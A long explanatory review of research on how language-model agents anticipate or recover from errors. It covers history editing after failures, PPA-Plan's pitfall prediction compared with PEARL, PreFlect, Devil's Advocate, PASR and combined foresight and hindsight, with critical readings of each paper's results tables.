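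Removing the failed call did not always help. In a further test, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters attempted 24 tasks, always choosing the most likely next token. With the normal history, 31 per cent of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failure. When the software deleted each failed step, the figure rose to 80 per cent, because the model received the same context as before and produced the same action. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure lowered the figure to 16 per cent, although with so few tasks the improvement over the normal history could be due to chance. An instruction not to repeat failed calls did not reliably reduce repetition.

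Verma's small coding models, by contrast, did better when they could not see their failed programs. They rarely wrote near-duplicate programs from the same prompt, so their retries had the variety that Gumaan's agent lacked. A fresh context can remove the influence of a failed attempt, but the model still needs a way to produce something different.

### When the history is clean but the error remains

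An agent's mistake can also change a file, a database or a booking, and editing the history does not undo that. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents at 319 points in tasks such as filling in a weekly plan, each after the agent had saved a wrong entry. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over. The researchers edited the history but left the wrong entry in place, and measured how many of the next two or three entries needing attention were correct at the end.

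When the history included a note that identified the error and gave the right value, 66 per cent of those entries ended up correct, compared with 51 per cent with a neutral note. With the history rewritten so that the agent appeared to have saved the right value, the figure was 44 per cent, compared with 50 per cent with the original history. Both edits showed the model the right value, but only the note made clear that the plan still needed fixing. Most of the note's benefit was in the entry it named. In a separate test, a note that identified the error without giving the right value had no clear effect.

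In a second experiment, an agent had just tried to change a database. The experiment varied whether the change had happened and whether the history recorded a success or a failure. When the change had not happened, the next model completed 45 per cent of tasks with an accurate record and 28 per cent with a false one. When it had happened, the model completed 49 per cent with an accurate record and 38 per cent with a false one. Accurate records led to better results in both cases, although the accurate and false records also differed in wording, which may explain part of the gap.

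Such mismatches also arise without interference. In the runs from which Pakhomov and colleagues took their 319 cases, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished. In 393 of those tasks, the final result contained a wrong entry that the agent's own tool had confirmed as saved. The tool had saved exactly what the agent asked for, so the confirmation gave the agent no reason to reconsider.

These results support removing an agent's opinions from its history while keeping the record of what it did. The compression Zang and colleagues propose follows this principle. Deleting a failed step, or rewriting it as a success, also removes the information the agent needs to repair the damage.

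## How does stating pitfalls before planning work?

If a flawed plan is hard to correct once written, it may be better to keep the model from writing it. PPA-Plan has a model list the mistakes it is likely to make on a question, then write a plan that avoids them. With three fairly small models, it answered questions about long documents more accurately on average than PEARL, the planning method it builds on. It beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning with two models but not with the third. Listing pitfalls seems to improve the plans, but much of the gain comes from fewer plans failing to run, and the experiments do not show that the method works by preventing anchoring.

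### Plans written as small programs

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) designed PEARL, in a paper of the same name, for questions about long texts. The model writes its plan as a short program. Each line calls an action, such as finding a character or comparing two things, and stores the result under a name that later lines can use:

output = ACTION(argument 1, argument 2, …)

An action is a description in plain language. GPT-4 compiled a list of actions from training questions and merged similar ones until 81 were left. While planning, the model sees only the question and this list. To run a line of the plan, the system gives the model the action's description and the whole document, then stores the reply as the output.

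If a plan breaks the format rules, a checking program returns an error message and the model repairs the plan. PEARL makes no other corrections to a plan when answering a question. On 1,000 questions about long stories and articles from the QuALITY dataset, GPT-4 scored 73.0 per cent with PEARL, 69.3 per cent when it reasoned step by step and 68.8 per cent when it answered directly. PEARL did better than direct answering on questions that depend on much of the text and slightly worse on the others.

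### From question to pitfalls to plan

Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *PPA-Plan*, kept PEARL's actions and its way of running a plan. They added a step that names pitfalls, and changed how the model writes and repairs the plan:

C = predict(q)

P₀ = plan(q, A, C)

Pₜ = correct(q, A, C, Fₜ₋₁), for t from 1 to at most 7

q is the question, A is the list of actions, and C is a set of up to three pitfalls. P₀ is the first plan, and each later P is a repaired plan. F is the latest failed plan and its error message. None of these formulas includes the document, so the model predicts the pitfalls and writes the plan from the question, without seeing the document.

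The predictor's instructions are to act as an exam designer and name one to three risky assumptions, without offering a solution. In one example from the prompts, the question is "How many times has Critten been a Nilly?" and the pitfall is assuming that the text states the total. A reader would have to find each mention and count them.

The planner receives the pitfalls and first writes a short passage on how to avoid them, which Kim and colleagues call strategy reasoning. In the example, it reasons that a search for a number would fail, so the plan should collect every occasion and then count them. The plan has two lines, in which CTX stands for the document:

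1. `all_nilly = FIND_ALL_ISSUES(CTX, "Critten been a Nilly")`
2. `num_nilly = COUNT_X(CTX, all_nilly)`

The corrector acts only if the plan breaks the format rules. In another example from the prompts, a plan stores a result as `room_desc` but the next line refers to `room_info`, and the corrector changes the name to match. The corrector receives the question, the pitfalls and the latest failed plan. Kim and colleagues leave out earlier failed plans because they could distract the model.

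They added strategy reasoning because models that receive only prohibitions often fail to follow them or find an alternative. In the Critten example, this step turns a negative constraint into a positive instruction. Often the pitfall already includes such an instruction. The prompt forbids solutions, but many of its sample pitfalls name the right approach along with the wrong one. The Critten pitfall does this by mentioning that the reader has to count. The planner therefore receives advice as well as prohibitions, and the experiments cannot separate their effects.

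### Results by model and question set

Kim and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B on four sets of questions. Accuracy is simple to measure on three of the sets: QuALITY, yes-or-no questions from ConditionalQA, and LongReason, whose documents are about 16,000 or 32,000 tokens long. The models answered in their own words without seeing the options, and GPT-4o then chose the option that best matched each answer.

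The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Step by step" is chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason before it answers.

| Model | Questions | Direct answer | Step by step | PEARL | PPA-Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | QuALITY | 71.6 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | ConditionalQA | 80.7 | 85.1 | 85.3 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | LongReason | 61.8 | 67.4 | 56.8 | 67.6 |
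| GPT-4o-mini | Average | 71.4 | 74.5 | 70.8 | 74.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | QuALITY | 68.5 | 68.1 | 68.5 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ConditionalQA | 77.7 | 82.2 | 80.1 | 79.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LongReason | 59.2 | 55.8 | 55.8 | 67.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Average | 68.5 | 68.7 | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | QuALITY | 70.8 | 68.3 | 72.7 | 75.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | ConditionalQA | 78.9 | 83.1 | 81.4 | 83.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | LongReason | 64.1 | 67.0 | 60.1 | 72.3 |
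| Qwen-2.5-14B | Average | 71.3 | 72.8 | 71.4 | 77.1 |

On average, PPA-Plan beat PEARL by 3.3 to 5.7 points. With GPT-4o-mini, it averaged 0.4 points below step-by-step reasoning, but with each of the other models it averaged about 4 points above. ReAct did worst, averaging between 52 and 64 per cent.

Most of PPA-Plan's advantage over PEARL comes from LongReason, where it scored 11 to 12 points higher. On ConditionalQA, PPA-Plan did worse than PEARL with two of the three models. With Llama, its lead over step-by-step reasoning comes entirely from LongReason, since both methods averaged about 75 per cent on the other two datasets. Only Qwen did better with PPA-Plan than with step-by-step reasoning on all three datasets.

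LongReason suits this method particularly well. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) built the set from short reasoning problems. They had a language model rewrite the facts of each problem as separate passages, then scattered these among unrelated ones. A plan to look for the answer in one place will usually fail, and the models most often predicted pitfalls about combining information from several places. Since every question requires this, one fixed warning about it might help as much as pitfalls written for each question, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

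The size of PPA-Plan's lead over PEARL also depends on which model judges the answers. On a sample of 200 LongReason questions with Qwen, PPA-Plan scored 60.5 per cent and PEARL 54.5 per cent when Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the judge. When GPT-4o was the judge, under a different prompt that stressed consistency with the evidence, both scored 69.0 per cent. Kim and colleagues observed that GPT-4o tends to pick an option even when the answer fits none of them, whereas Claude picks none.

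The PPA-Plan paper also emphasises a second measure, in which another model estimates, from 0 to 100, how likely an answer is to logically imply the correct one. Llama scored 70.0 with PPA-Plan and 30.6 with step-by-step reasoning, which the paper interprets as a sign that the constraints lead to sounder reasoning. But PEARL, which plans without stating pitfalls first, scored 68.9. With the other two models, too, PEARL achieved more than four-fifths of PPA-Plan's gain over step-by-step reasoning. Most of the improvement therefore comes from working through a plan, whether or not it includes pitfalls.

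The PPA-Plan paper uses the same measure to explain the method's weaker ConditionalQA results. It argues that PPA-Plan's answers contain so much analysis that the scoring model treats some of it as noise. That may be true of this measure, but it does not explain why GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 4 points lower with PPA-Plan than with PEARL, because a different judge determined accuracy.

### How much do the pitfalls contribute?

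The results above include only questions that every method answered, so they leave out those on which a plan failed to run. Such failures were common. PEARL's plans failed on 9 to 46 per cent of questions with GPT-4o-mini, depending on the set, and on 39 to 66 per cent with Llama. PPA-Plan's plans failed on 0.4 to 7 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and 20 to 35 per cent with Llama. The largest drop was on Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, where GPT-4o-mini's failure rate fell from 45.9 to 1.0 per cent.

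Kim and colleagues ran reduced versions of the system on the full LongReason set to find out what each component contributes. The ordinary planner in the table uses PEARL's prompt. All figures are percentages.

| Version | GPT-4o-mini: correct | GPT-4o-mini: plans that ran | Qwen: correct | Qwen: plans that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner | 37.7 | not given | 40.9 | not given |
| Ordinary planner with pitfalls | 53.1 | 79.7 | 48.5 | 67.4 |
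| Pitfalls and strategy reasoning | 47.5 | 74.3 | 50.6 | 72.9 |
| Full system with the new corrector | 60.9 | 93.3 | 59.8 | 86.0 |

Adding pitfalls to the ordinary planner, with nothing else changed, raised accuracy by 15.4 points for GPT-4o-mini and 7.6 points for Qwen. This is the most direct evidence that the pitfalls help. Adding strategy reasoning then lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 5.6 points, apparently because more elaborate plans broke the format rules more often. The new corrector more than made up for that loss.

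Strategy reasoning and the corrector mainly changed how many plans ran, and neither seems to have made the plans that ran more accurate. If failed plans counted as wrong answers, dividing overall accuracy by the share of plans that ran gives the accuracy of those plans. For GPT-4o-mini, this was 67 per cent with pitfalls alone, 64 per cent with strategy reasoning added and 65 per cent with the full system. For Qwen, the figures were 72, 69 and 70 per cent.

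The pitfalls probably made the plans that ran more accurate. Kim and colleagues do not report how many of the ordinary planner's plans ran, but PEARL, which uses the same planning prompt, produced plans that failed to run on 34.3 per cent of LongReason questions with GPT-4o-mini and 30.7 per cent with Qwen. If the ordinary planner's plans failed equally often, those that ran gave the right answer about 57 per cent of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 59 per cent with Qwen, and adding pitfalls raised that accuracy by about 9 and 13 points. This estimate is rough because the plans that ran did not always cover the same questions, but it is close to the 11- and 12-point leads that planning with pitfalls had over PEARL on the LongReason questions every method could answer.

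It's unclear why the pitfalls help. No version kept strategy reasoning and the corrector but removed the pitfalls, so the experiment can't show how much the full system depends on them. It also had no version that gave the planner other text of similar length, such as three useful observations about the question. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from thinking about the question before planning rather than from knowing what to avoid.

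PEARL's high failure rate is also partly due to the models used. When Sun and colleagues ran it with GPT-4, only 4 of 1,000 questions still lacked a valid plan after the repairs, and GPT-4 answered those directly. With GPT-4o-mini, 27.4 per cent of PEARL's plans failed on questions from the same source. PPA-Plan would gain much less from making plans run if the models were stronger, or if they answered directly whenever a plan failed.

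### Does the method prevent anchoring?

Kim and colleagues present PPA-Plan as a response to anchoring. They argue that models tend to keep a wrong assumption once they have made it, so preventing the error should work better than repairing it. The two works they cite for this give it little support. Huang and colleagues blamed models' poor judgement of their own reasoning, not anchoring. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023) is a general survey covering topics from perception to tool use. Kim and colleagues did not measure anchoring themselves.

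Kim and colleagues' comparison of PPA-Plan with PEARL could not have revealed anchoring either. They describe PEARL as revising plans reactively, but when answering questions it repairs only a plan's format. PPA-Plan's corrector also repairs only the format and is prompted to leave the plan's logic alone. Neither system looks for a wrong assumption in a finished plan, so the experiment compares two ways of writing a first plan. Self-Refine and Reflexion do revise content, and Kim and colleagues say both anchor on faulty output, but they did not test either one. ReAct, which can also change its plan, scored lowest, but the results do not show whether anchoring was the reason.

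A better test would give one planner the pitfalls before it writes a plan, and give another the same pitfalls after it has written a plan, so that it can revise. If models anchor on their plans, the pitfalls should help the second planner less. If both planners did equally well, the benefit would come from the information in the pitfalls rather than from its timing.

Better planning can also prevent only some errors. Sun and colleagues examined 40 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly with PEARL. In 11 cases, the scoring was wrong or the question made sense only with its answer options. Of the other 29 errors, 7 came from a bad plan and 22 from mistakes in carrying out a sound one. The proportions may differ for weaker models, and a more careful plan could make its steps easier to carry out. But for GPT-4, anchoring on a bad plan could explain at most about a quarter of the 29 errors.

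Shen, Shen and Yao (2026) do compare Reflexion with *CoMem*, a later system that also predicts failures before the first attempt. They trained a copy of the model to make these predictions from two similar past problems, one that the model had eventually solved and one that it had not. The solver receives predictions before it starts, and new ones alongside its own reflections after each failure. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Qwen3-8B solved 50.4 per cent with Reflexion and 59.7 per cent with CoMem.

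Some of that improvement comes from a second stage, in which CoMem looks up a solution to a similar problem. A rival system with the same lookup but no predictions reached 53.9 per cent, which suggests that the predictions added at most about 6 points. But the predictions appeared before every attempt, so the gain doesn't show how much they helped the first one. CoMem also reflects on its failures, so its results show that anticipation can add to reflection but don't show whether it can replace it.

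### When the predicted pitfall is wrong

A model that reads only the question has to guess what the document contains. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the predictor gives a warning that explicit dates shouldn't be expected, so the plan is to work out the order of events from context. If the document did give dates, this warning would steer the model away from the easiest way to find the answer.

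Qwen's warnings were often wrong. Kim and colleagues used Claude 4.5 Sonnet to check about 300 pitfalls that Qwen had predicted for 100 LongReason questions. Claude labelled 31.9 per cent as ungrounded (nothing in the document supported them) and 21.9 per cent as harmful (they pointed away from the correct reasoning). Qwen's accuracy was 64.6 per cent with ungrounded or harmful pitfalls and 71.2 per cent with valid ones.

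Kim and colleagues take the small gap of 6.6 points as a sign that the method tolerates bad pitfalls, but the comparison can't establish this because they did not rerun the same questions with the bad pitfalls removed or corrected. A vague or difficult question could easily lead to both a bad pitfall and a wrong answer, even if the pitfall did no damage. In that case, the gap would overstate the harm.

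The counting method could also hide harm. The published percentages fit whole numbers of pitfalls, not of questions. Of the 96 invalid pitfalls, 62 belonged to questions that Qwen answered correctly, as did 146 of the 205 valid ones. A question with both valid and invalid pitfalls therefore counts in both groups, which tends to bring the two rates closer together. With only 100 questions, the data are compatible with no harm or with a loss of well over 10 percentage points.

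The same figures imply 66 harmful pitfalls. A question normally has at most three pitfalls, so between 22 and 66 of the 100 questions had at least one harmful pitfall. Every harmful pitfall seems to have been ungrounded, because the share of invalid pitfalls is no larger than the share of ungrounded ones.

A model judge attributed 63 per cent of the invalid pitfalls to "structural hallucination", which seems to mean inventing features of the document's layout, even though the predictor's prompt forbids assumptions about the structure of the text. The second most common fault was overthinking, at 48 per cent, and a pitfall could have several faults. Kim and colleagues attribute both faults to predicting pitfalls before reading the document, which they chose to do for efficiency. They plan to add a check on whether each pitfall is valid.

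The model also writes pitfalls before it has seen the evidence, so it could anchor on a wrong one just as it might on a draft. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn of something similar in *Self-Retrospection Distillation*. They trained models to predict, before acting, what a completed attempt would reveal, including likely pitfalls. They then tested four trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B on ALFWorld's household tasks, with and without a written prediction at the start. One version improved from 68.5 to 73.5 per cent. The other three changed by at most 11 out of 800 attempts, which the researchers treat as no change.

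In the one prediction examined closely, the model had taken a limit on how many objects the agent could carry and applied it to the place where the objects belonged. During training, later updates can correct an error like this, but a prediction written before acting influences the whole attempt. Writing pitfalls down may also have helped little because these models had already learned to anticipate them. Even so, this experiment provides the comparison with and without written pitfalls that PPA-Plan lacks, and it gives little reason to expect a gain in every model.

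### What the extra steps cost

Kim and colleagues report that PPA-Plan uses fewer tokens than PEARL. On the 16,000-token LongReason questions, GPT-4o-mini used an average of 7,275 tokens with PPA-Plan and 8,207 with PEARL. These averages can't include running the plan, because reading the document once would take about 16,000 tokens. They do not seem to include all of the planning either, because PPA-Plan requires at least two model calls, one for the pitfalls and one for the plan, and the reported average is 1.44 calls.

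Running the plan probably uses far more tokens than writing it, because the model receives the whole document again for most steps. Together, pitfalls and strategy reasoning lengthened Qwen's LongReason plans from an average of 4.5 steps to 5.7. With a 16,000-token document, the extra steps could require up to 20,000 more tokens per question, many times the reported saving of about 900. Running a complete plan could take around 90,000 tokens, whereas with step-by-step reasoning the model reads the document once. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slow and suggest storing the processed document so the model need not reprocess it at every step.

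The longer plans also contained more inference, summarising and evaluation, and fewer simple searches for characters or dialogue. Kim and colleagues regard this as more sophisticated planning, but extra steps are not always useful. When Sun and colleagues had people review PEARL's plans, the most frequent criticism was unnecessary steps.

### Would it help newer models?

All three models date from 2024 and were small even then. Kim and colleagues presented the work in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, when far stronger models were available. The two open models, whose reasoning is more limited, improved the most, and GPT-4o-mini did about as well with step-by-step reasoning alone. Very weak models may not benefit either, because they struggle to produce a valid plan even with the corrector.

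Simpler methods also score well on LongReason. In Ling and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini scored 66.8 per cent on the shorter documents and 65.5 per cent on the longer ones with a single step-by-step answer. Qwen-2.5-14B scored 70.9 and 68.1 per cent. On the full set of questions, PPA-Plan scored 60.9 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and 59.8 per cent with Qwen. The comparison is unfair because Ling and colleagues' models could see the answer options, which makes the questions easier, and Kim and colleagues ran Qwen at reduced numerical precision. Still, someone who has the options may do better by giving them to the model than by adding a planning system. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model from the same year, scored 79.7 and 77.8 per cent with one call.

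Newer models may gain less from PPA-Plan because they follow formats more reliably and often reason at length before answering, possibly about the same pitfalls. They might also predict pitfalls more accurately, although their predictions still can't draw on a document they haven't processed.

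## Is it better to anticipate errors or to reflect on them afterwards?

Doing both works best, and neither is clearly better than the other. Looking for errors before acting (foresight) can prevent irreversible damage but relies on guesses, whereas correcting errors after a failed action or attempt (hindsight) can use evidence but comes late. In experiments, either one alone usually produces small gains. The systems with large gains check their plans before acting and also learn from failures.

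### Complete instructions in the first prompt

It is better to state a known requirement in the first prompt than to leave it for revision. Huang and colleagues showed this in 2023 with a Self-Refine task in which the model writes a text that includes a list of given words. The original first prompt did not clearly ask for every word, but the feedback prompt had the model look for missing ones. When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-3.5, a single call scored 53.0 per cent for word coverage, and refinement raised that to 61.1 per cent.

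When the first prompt included a sentence asking for all the required words, a single call scored 81.8 per cent. Refinement brought the total to seven calls and lowered the score to 75.1 per cent. The revisions removed more of the required words than they added, although a missing word is one of the easiest faults to check for.

This result supports giving complete instructions, but it does not show that prohibitions help. The added sentence told the model what to include, and writing it took no foresight because the requirement was part of the task from the start. Huang and colleagues did not test a negative version, such as an instruction not to leave any word out. They showed that a revision loop can appear to correct errors when it is really supplying part of the instructions late.

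### Checking a plan against past failures

Most planning errors are harder to foresee than a missing word. *PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) collects common errors from an agent's past runs and uses them to check new plans before the agent acts. PPA-Plan instead has a model predict each question's pitfalls from the question alone.

To build the list, they ran an agent based on GPT-4.1 three times on each of 100 questions that require combining several facts. They kept the 32 questions on which it succeeded in some runs and failed in others, since a successful run shows that the agent could have avoided the error. Gemini 3 Pro compared the runs and wrote 68 diagnoses, which a model merged into four types of error. They dropped one type because it concerned single searches, not plans. That left three types: failing to check an answer against every condition in the question, persisting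 with a tool that does not work, and relying on search summaries without reading the pages.

When the agent writes a plan, a reviewer (the same model in a separate conversation) receives the task, the plan, the available tools and a summary of any actions so far. The reviewer either approves the plan or names up to two critical errors. If it finds any, it revises the plan using examples from past failures and successes. The agent then starts work and can ask for a new plan whenever it gets stuck, which goes through the same review.

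One task asked for the meaning of a symbol on a personal website that had gone offline. The agent spent 14 steps on dead links and irrelevant results before asking for a new plan. The new plan was to find an image of the page in an internet archive, but the reviewer pointed out that the agent's tools could not retrieve such images and changed the plan to reading the archived page's text. The agent had the answer by step 18. Anticipating the error prevented one more wasted attempt, but only after many failures had ruled out the obvious approaches.

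Wang and colleagues tested PreFlect on the 165 validation tasks of GAIA. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with one attempt per task.

| Agent | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 46.1 | 50.3 |
| Base agent with Reflexion | 49.7 | 52.7 |
| Base agent with Self-Refine | 49.7 | 50.9 |
| PreFlect without the list of errors | 50.3 | not given |
| PreFlect without replanning | 51.5 | not given |
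| Full PreFlect | 58.2 | 59.4 |

With GPT-4.1, the full system solved 96 tasks, while Reflexion and Self-Refine each solved 82. On so few tasks, this lead could be partly luck. If the scores came from independent samples, the margin of error on the 8.5-point gap would be about 11 points, although it may be smaller because every agent attempted the same tasks. PreFlect also led with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and adding it to a different agent system, OWL, raised the score from 50.3 to 60.6 per cent. We can therefore conclude fairly safely that PreFlect improves on a plain agent, but its lead over the other reflection methods is less certain. On 100 short factual questions, it scored 83 per cent with GPT-4.1, compared with 79 for Reflexion, but with Gemini it tied with Self-Refine at 81.

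### What PreFlect's foresight consists of

Without the list of past errors, PreFlect solved 83 tasks, one more than Reflexion or Self-Refine. Anticipating errors without the list was therefore hardly better than reflecting on them afterwards, even with replanning. Most of PreFlect's advantage over these methods depends on the list, which itself comes from reflection, since it summarises what went wrong on earlier tasks.

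Replanning mattered about as much. The agent solved 38 of the 53 easiest tasks with replanning but only 29 without it, one fewer than the base agent. Wang and colleagues suggest that a carefully reviewed plan can become too rigid for the agent to recover from a small mistake while carrying it out.

PreFlect still revises a draft. Its reviewer reads a finished plan before the agent acts, and is told not to start from scratch if the plan is already good. It could therefore anchor on a flawed plan, just as Self-Refine could. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the list of errors would help more in the planner's first prompt. They also did not give the list to Reflexion or Self-Refine, so its benefit may come from the information in it rather than from when the model receives it.

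The reviewer found critical errors in 74 per cent of the plans it saw. Nearly two-thirds of these errors were failures to check every condition, and almost all the rest concerned the choice of tools. It isn't clear how many of the flagged plans would have failed. A reviewer with a short list of common errors may find them even where they would do no harm, and the test does not measure how often the reviewer made a sound plan worse.

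Extra spending is unlikely to explain PreFlect's gain over the base agent. Running the GAIA tasks cost $54.48 with PreFlect and $46.31 with the base agent. At the base agent's average of about 28 cents per task, the $8.17 difference would pay for about 29 more attempts. Even if the base agent used them all on tasks it had failed, it would have to solve 20 to match PreFlect. The comparison with methods that reflect afterwards is less clear because Wang and colleagues do not report what Reflexion and Self-Refine cost.

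### Backup actions on the web

An earlier system anticipated failure one action at a time. *Devil's Advocate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 tasks on simulated shopping, mapping and discussion websites. The agent divided each task into smaller ones. Whenever it chose an action, it was prompted again to propose alternatives in case that choice was wrong, and the software stored them. The agent then carried out its first choice and checked whether the result served the current goal. If not, it went back to the earlier page and tried an alternative. It revised the whole plan only when it ran out of alternatives.

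In one task, the agent had to find the colour of a picture frame that the user had bought in a certain month. Several orders matched the month, so it opened one and kept the others as backups. When the first order did not contain a frame, it went back and opened another without needing a new plan.

After up to seven rounds of planning, the agent that asked about failure in advance had solved 23.5 per cent of the 812 tasks. A tree-search agent, which also explored several actions from each page, solved 22.7 per cent, and an agent that followed one course at a time solved 19.8 per cent. All three could revise their plans after failing. The lead over tree search is only about six or seven tasks, so the experiment gives little evidence that asking about failure in advance produces better alternatives than sampling several actions. Asking in advance did reduce replanning, to an average of 0.64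 revisions per task, compared with 1.16 for tree search and 2.03 for the agent that followed one course at a time.

This kind of foresight cannot prevent an irreversible mistake. The agent always tries its first choice before any backup, so the method depends on being able to go back. The agent can usually go back after opening a page, but not after sending a message or deleting an account.

The agent also produced a clear example of a revised plan that kept its original flaw. The task was to draft a refund request on a page with a single box for the message. The first plan was to type the order number, the reason and the amount into separate fields, which did not exist. After failing, the agent added the actual order number, the purchase date and the exact amount, but still planned to use separate fields. The prompt for the new plan included the failed one, so this may be anchoring, although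 the agent may have misread the page both times.

### Learning to revise while writing

A model can also look for errors while it is still writing. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this with a method called PASR. The model decides whether and when to revise, marks the revisions in its reasoning, and continues from the revised reasoning.

The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and becomes more likely to write those that earn higher rewards. The reward for each answer was

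reward = format + accuracy + refinement

The format term was 1 if the model marked its reasoning, revisions and answer correctly, and −1 if not. For accuracy, another model scored the answer from 0 to 1 against a reference answer. The refinement term compared that score with the average score of several answers to the same question written without marked revisions. It was 1 if the new answer was clearly better, −1 if clearly worse, and −0.5 if there was little difference, to discourage the model from making revisions that achieved nothing.

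Han and colleagues trained the models on about 40,000 general questions and tested them on ten sets covering mathematics, science, common sense, reading and summarising. The table gives the average scores.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 55.9 | 60.9 | 66.8 |
| Prompt to revise while writing | 40.2 | 51.4 | 60.3 |
| Self-Refine | 57.5 | 65.0 | 66.2 |
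| PASR | 61.7 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| Self-Refine using the correct answers | 62.3 | 72.8 | 72.5 |

PASR raised the average by 5 to 8 points, and with it Qwen3-8B used 41.6 per cent fewer tokens than it did for ordinary answers. Telling the models to revise as they wrote, without training them to do so, lowered the average by 6 to 16 points. Revising early helped these models only when they had been trained to do it.

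Self-Refine did better than PASR when it could use the correct answers to find and fix errors. Those answers would not be available for new questions, but the result shows that good evidence after the draft can help more than an earlier chance to revise.

It is less certain that PASR's gains come from correcting errors. Another model classified 2,678 of the revisions made during training. Most brought the answer closer to the request or added missing information, and relatively few corrected mistakes. In one published example, the model revised its plan for a historical timeline to include pictures and videos. Kang and colleagues found that training on traces with more reflection improved models mainly by giving them better first answers, and the same could be true of PASR. Preventing the trained model from revising would show how much the revisions contribute, but Han and colleagues do not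 report such a test.

They do report that PASR correctly answered 235 of the 267 questions that the untrained model got wrong. This compares answers by two different models, so it does not show that revision turned 235 wrong drafts into right ones. The sample also seems unrepresentative, because the untrained model answered only 117 of the 384 questions in it correctly. If PASR also answered those 117 correctly, accuracy on the sample would have risen from 30 to 92 per cent, far more than it rose on the ten test sets.

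### Before acting, after acting or both

*Learning from Trials and Errors* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of foresight and hindsight, using simulated household robots. The small model it tested could do either or both. Before acting, the model could propose several actions, predict how well each would work and choose the best. After acting, it could assess what had happened and use that assessment to update its own weights during the task. It also reassessed earlier actions, because an action can succeed at first and cause trouble later. For example, a robot may put a small object in the only space large enough for a bigger one.

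The table gives the percentage of tasks the robot completed.

| Reflection | Packing | Selecting objects | Ordered steps | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 17.6 | 11.1 | 12.9 | 10.4 |
| Before acting | 6.4 | 11.8 | 19.0 | 12.9 | 12.5 |
| After acting | 33.5 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 11.5 |
| Both | 44.7 | 32.4 | 31.7 | 25.8 | 33.7 |

On average, foresight and hindsight each added only one or two points, but together they added 23. Hong and colleagues attribute this to each making up for a weakness of the other. Without hindsight, a model stays overconfident because nothing corrects its predictions. A model that only learns afterwards chooses poor actions and learns little from them.

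Hindsight alone greatly improved scores on packing, where a failed attempt shows whether an object fits, but lowered them on the other tasks. The packing score of 33.5 per cent may be wrong, since the other percentages imply 47 packing tasks and 33.5 per cent is not a possible score on 47. The other task groups are also small, with roughly 30 to 60 tasks each.

The balance between foresight and hindsight was different in a second test, in which a simulated robot arm placed objects in a cupboard. The arm fitted 44.5 per cent of the objects without reflection, 45.2 per cent with foresight, 53.5 per cent with hindsight and 60.2 per cent with both. Hindsight was clearly more useful here, probably because it is hard to judge in advance whether an object will fit, but obvious afterwards. Hindsight changed the model's weights in both tests, so the results may not apply to agents that only add written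 reflections to their context. Two methods of this kind, Reflexion and Self-Refine, scored only 9.9 and 11.2 per cent in the household tasks.

### When the prediction is accurate

Better predictions do not necessarily solve the problem. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models try out actions in an exact copy of their environment before taking them, so the models could see what an action would do instead of guessing. The tasks included navigating rooms, moving objects with a robot arm and solving box-pushing puzzles.

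Even so, average success fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one and rose by only one or two points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 improved most at crossing a frozen lake without falling in, where its success rate rose from 77 to 89 per cent. When Qian and colleagues required the models to simulate actions before taking them, performance fell further. Simulating may have left the agents with fewer real actions, because each simulation counts towards a limited number of steps in the published procedure. But the agents also planned repeatedly without making progress, and often misread the simulation results.

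Qian and colleagues also found that foresight can strengthen a wrong first guess. For questions about images, the models could ask a video generator to show what would happen. They tended to request a simulation of their current guess, and the generator could produce a plausible scene that matched the guess even when it was wrong. The researchers suggest simulating several possibilities and comparing each with the evidence, which would make the model less likely to treat a video of its guess as proof.

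### When is it worth checking first?

Whether to check before acting depends on how much a failure costs. In its simplest form, the calculation is

net benefit = (failures prevented − failures caused) × cost of a failure − cost of checking

In an invented example, an agent writes 100 plans, 20 of them bad. A reviewer fixes 8 of the bad plans but spoils 4 of the good ones, so review prevents 4 failures overall. Reviewing all 100 plans takes as much work as 10 attempts. If a failure only requires one more attempt, review saves 4 attempts but uses the work of 10, so it would be more efficient to act and retry. If a failure destroys data that would take the equivalent of 10 attempts to replace, review saves the work of 40 attempts and still uses only 10.

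An ordinary success rate does not show this difference because it counts a mistyped search and a deleted file as equal failures. *SIMMER* (2026) counts irreversible failures separately. It compares reviewing a finished plan against a checklist with predicting the effect of each action while writing the plan, which is a useful model for future tests.

A second advantage of foresight is that an error the agent never makes does not enter its history. Earlier experiments showed that failed attempts can lead an agent to repeat them, and the agent's own arguments for a bad plan can lead it to stick with that plan. But foresight also adds text to the context, and a wrong warning can mislead the agent in the same way. PreFlect keeps the record of failed steps when it makes a new plan, so it does not fully avoid a contaminated history. It does limit what the agent adds when asking for a new plan,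 by having it report only the difficulty it met and not propose a solution.

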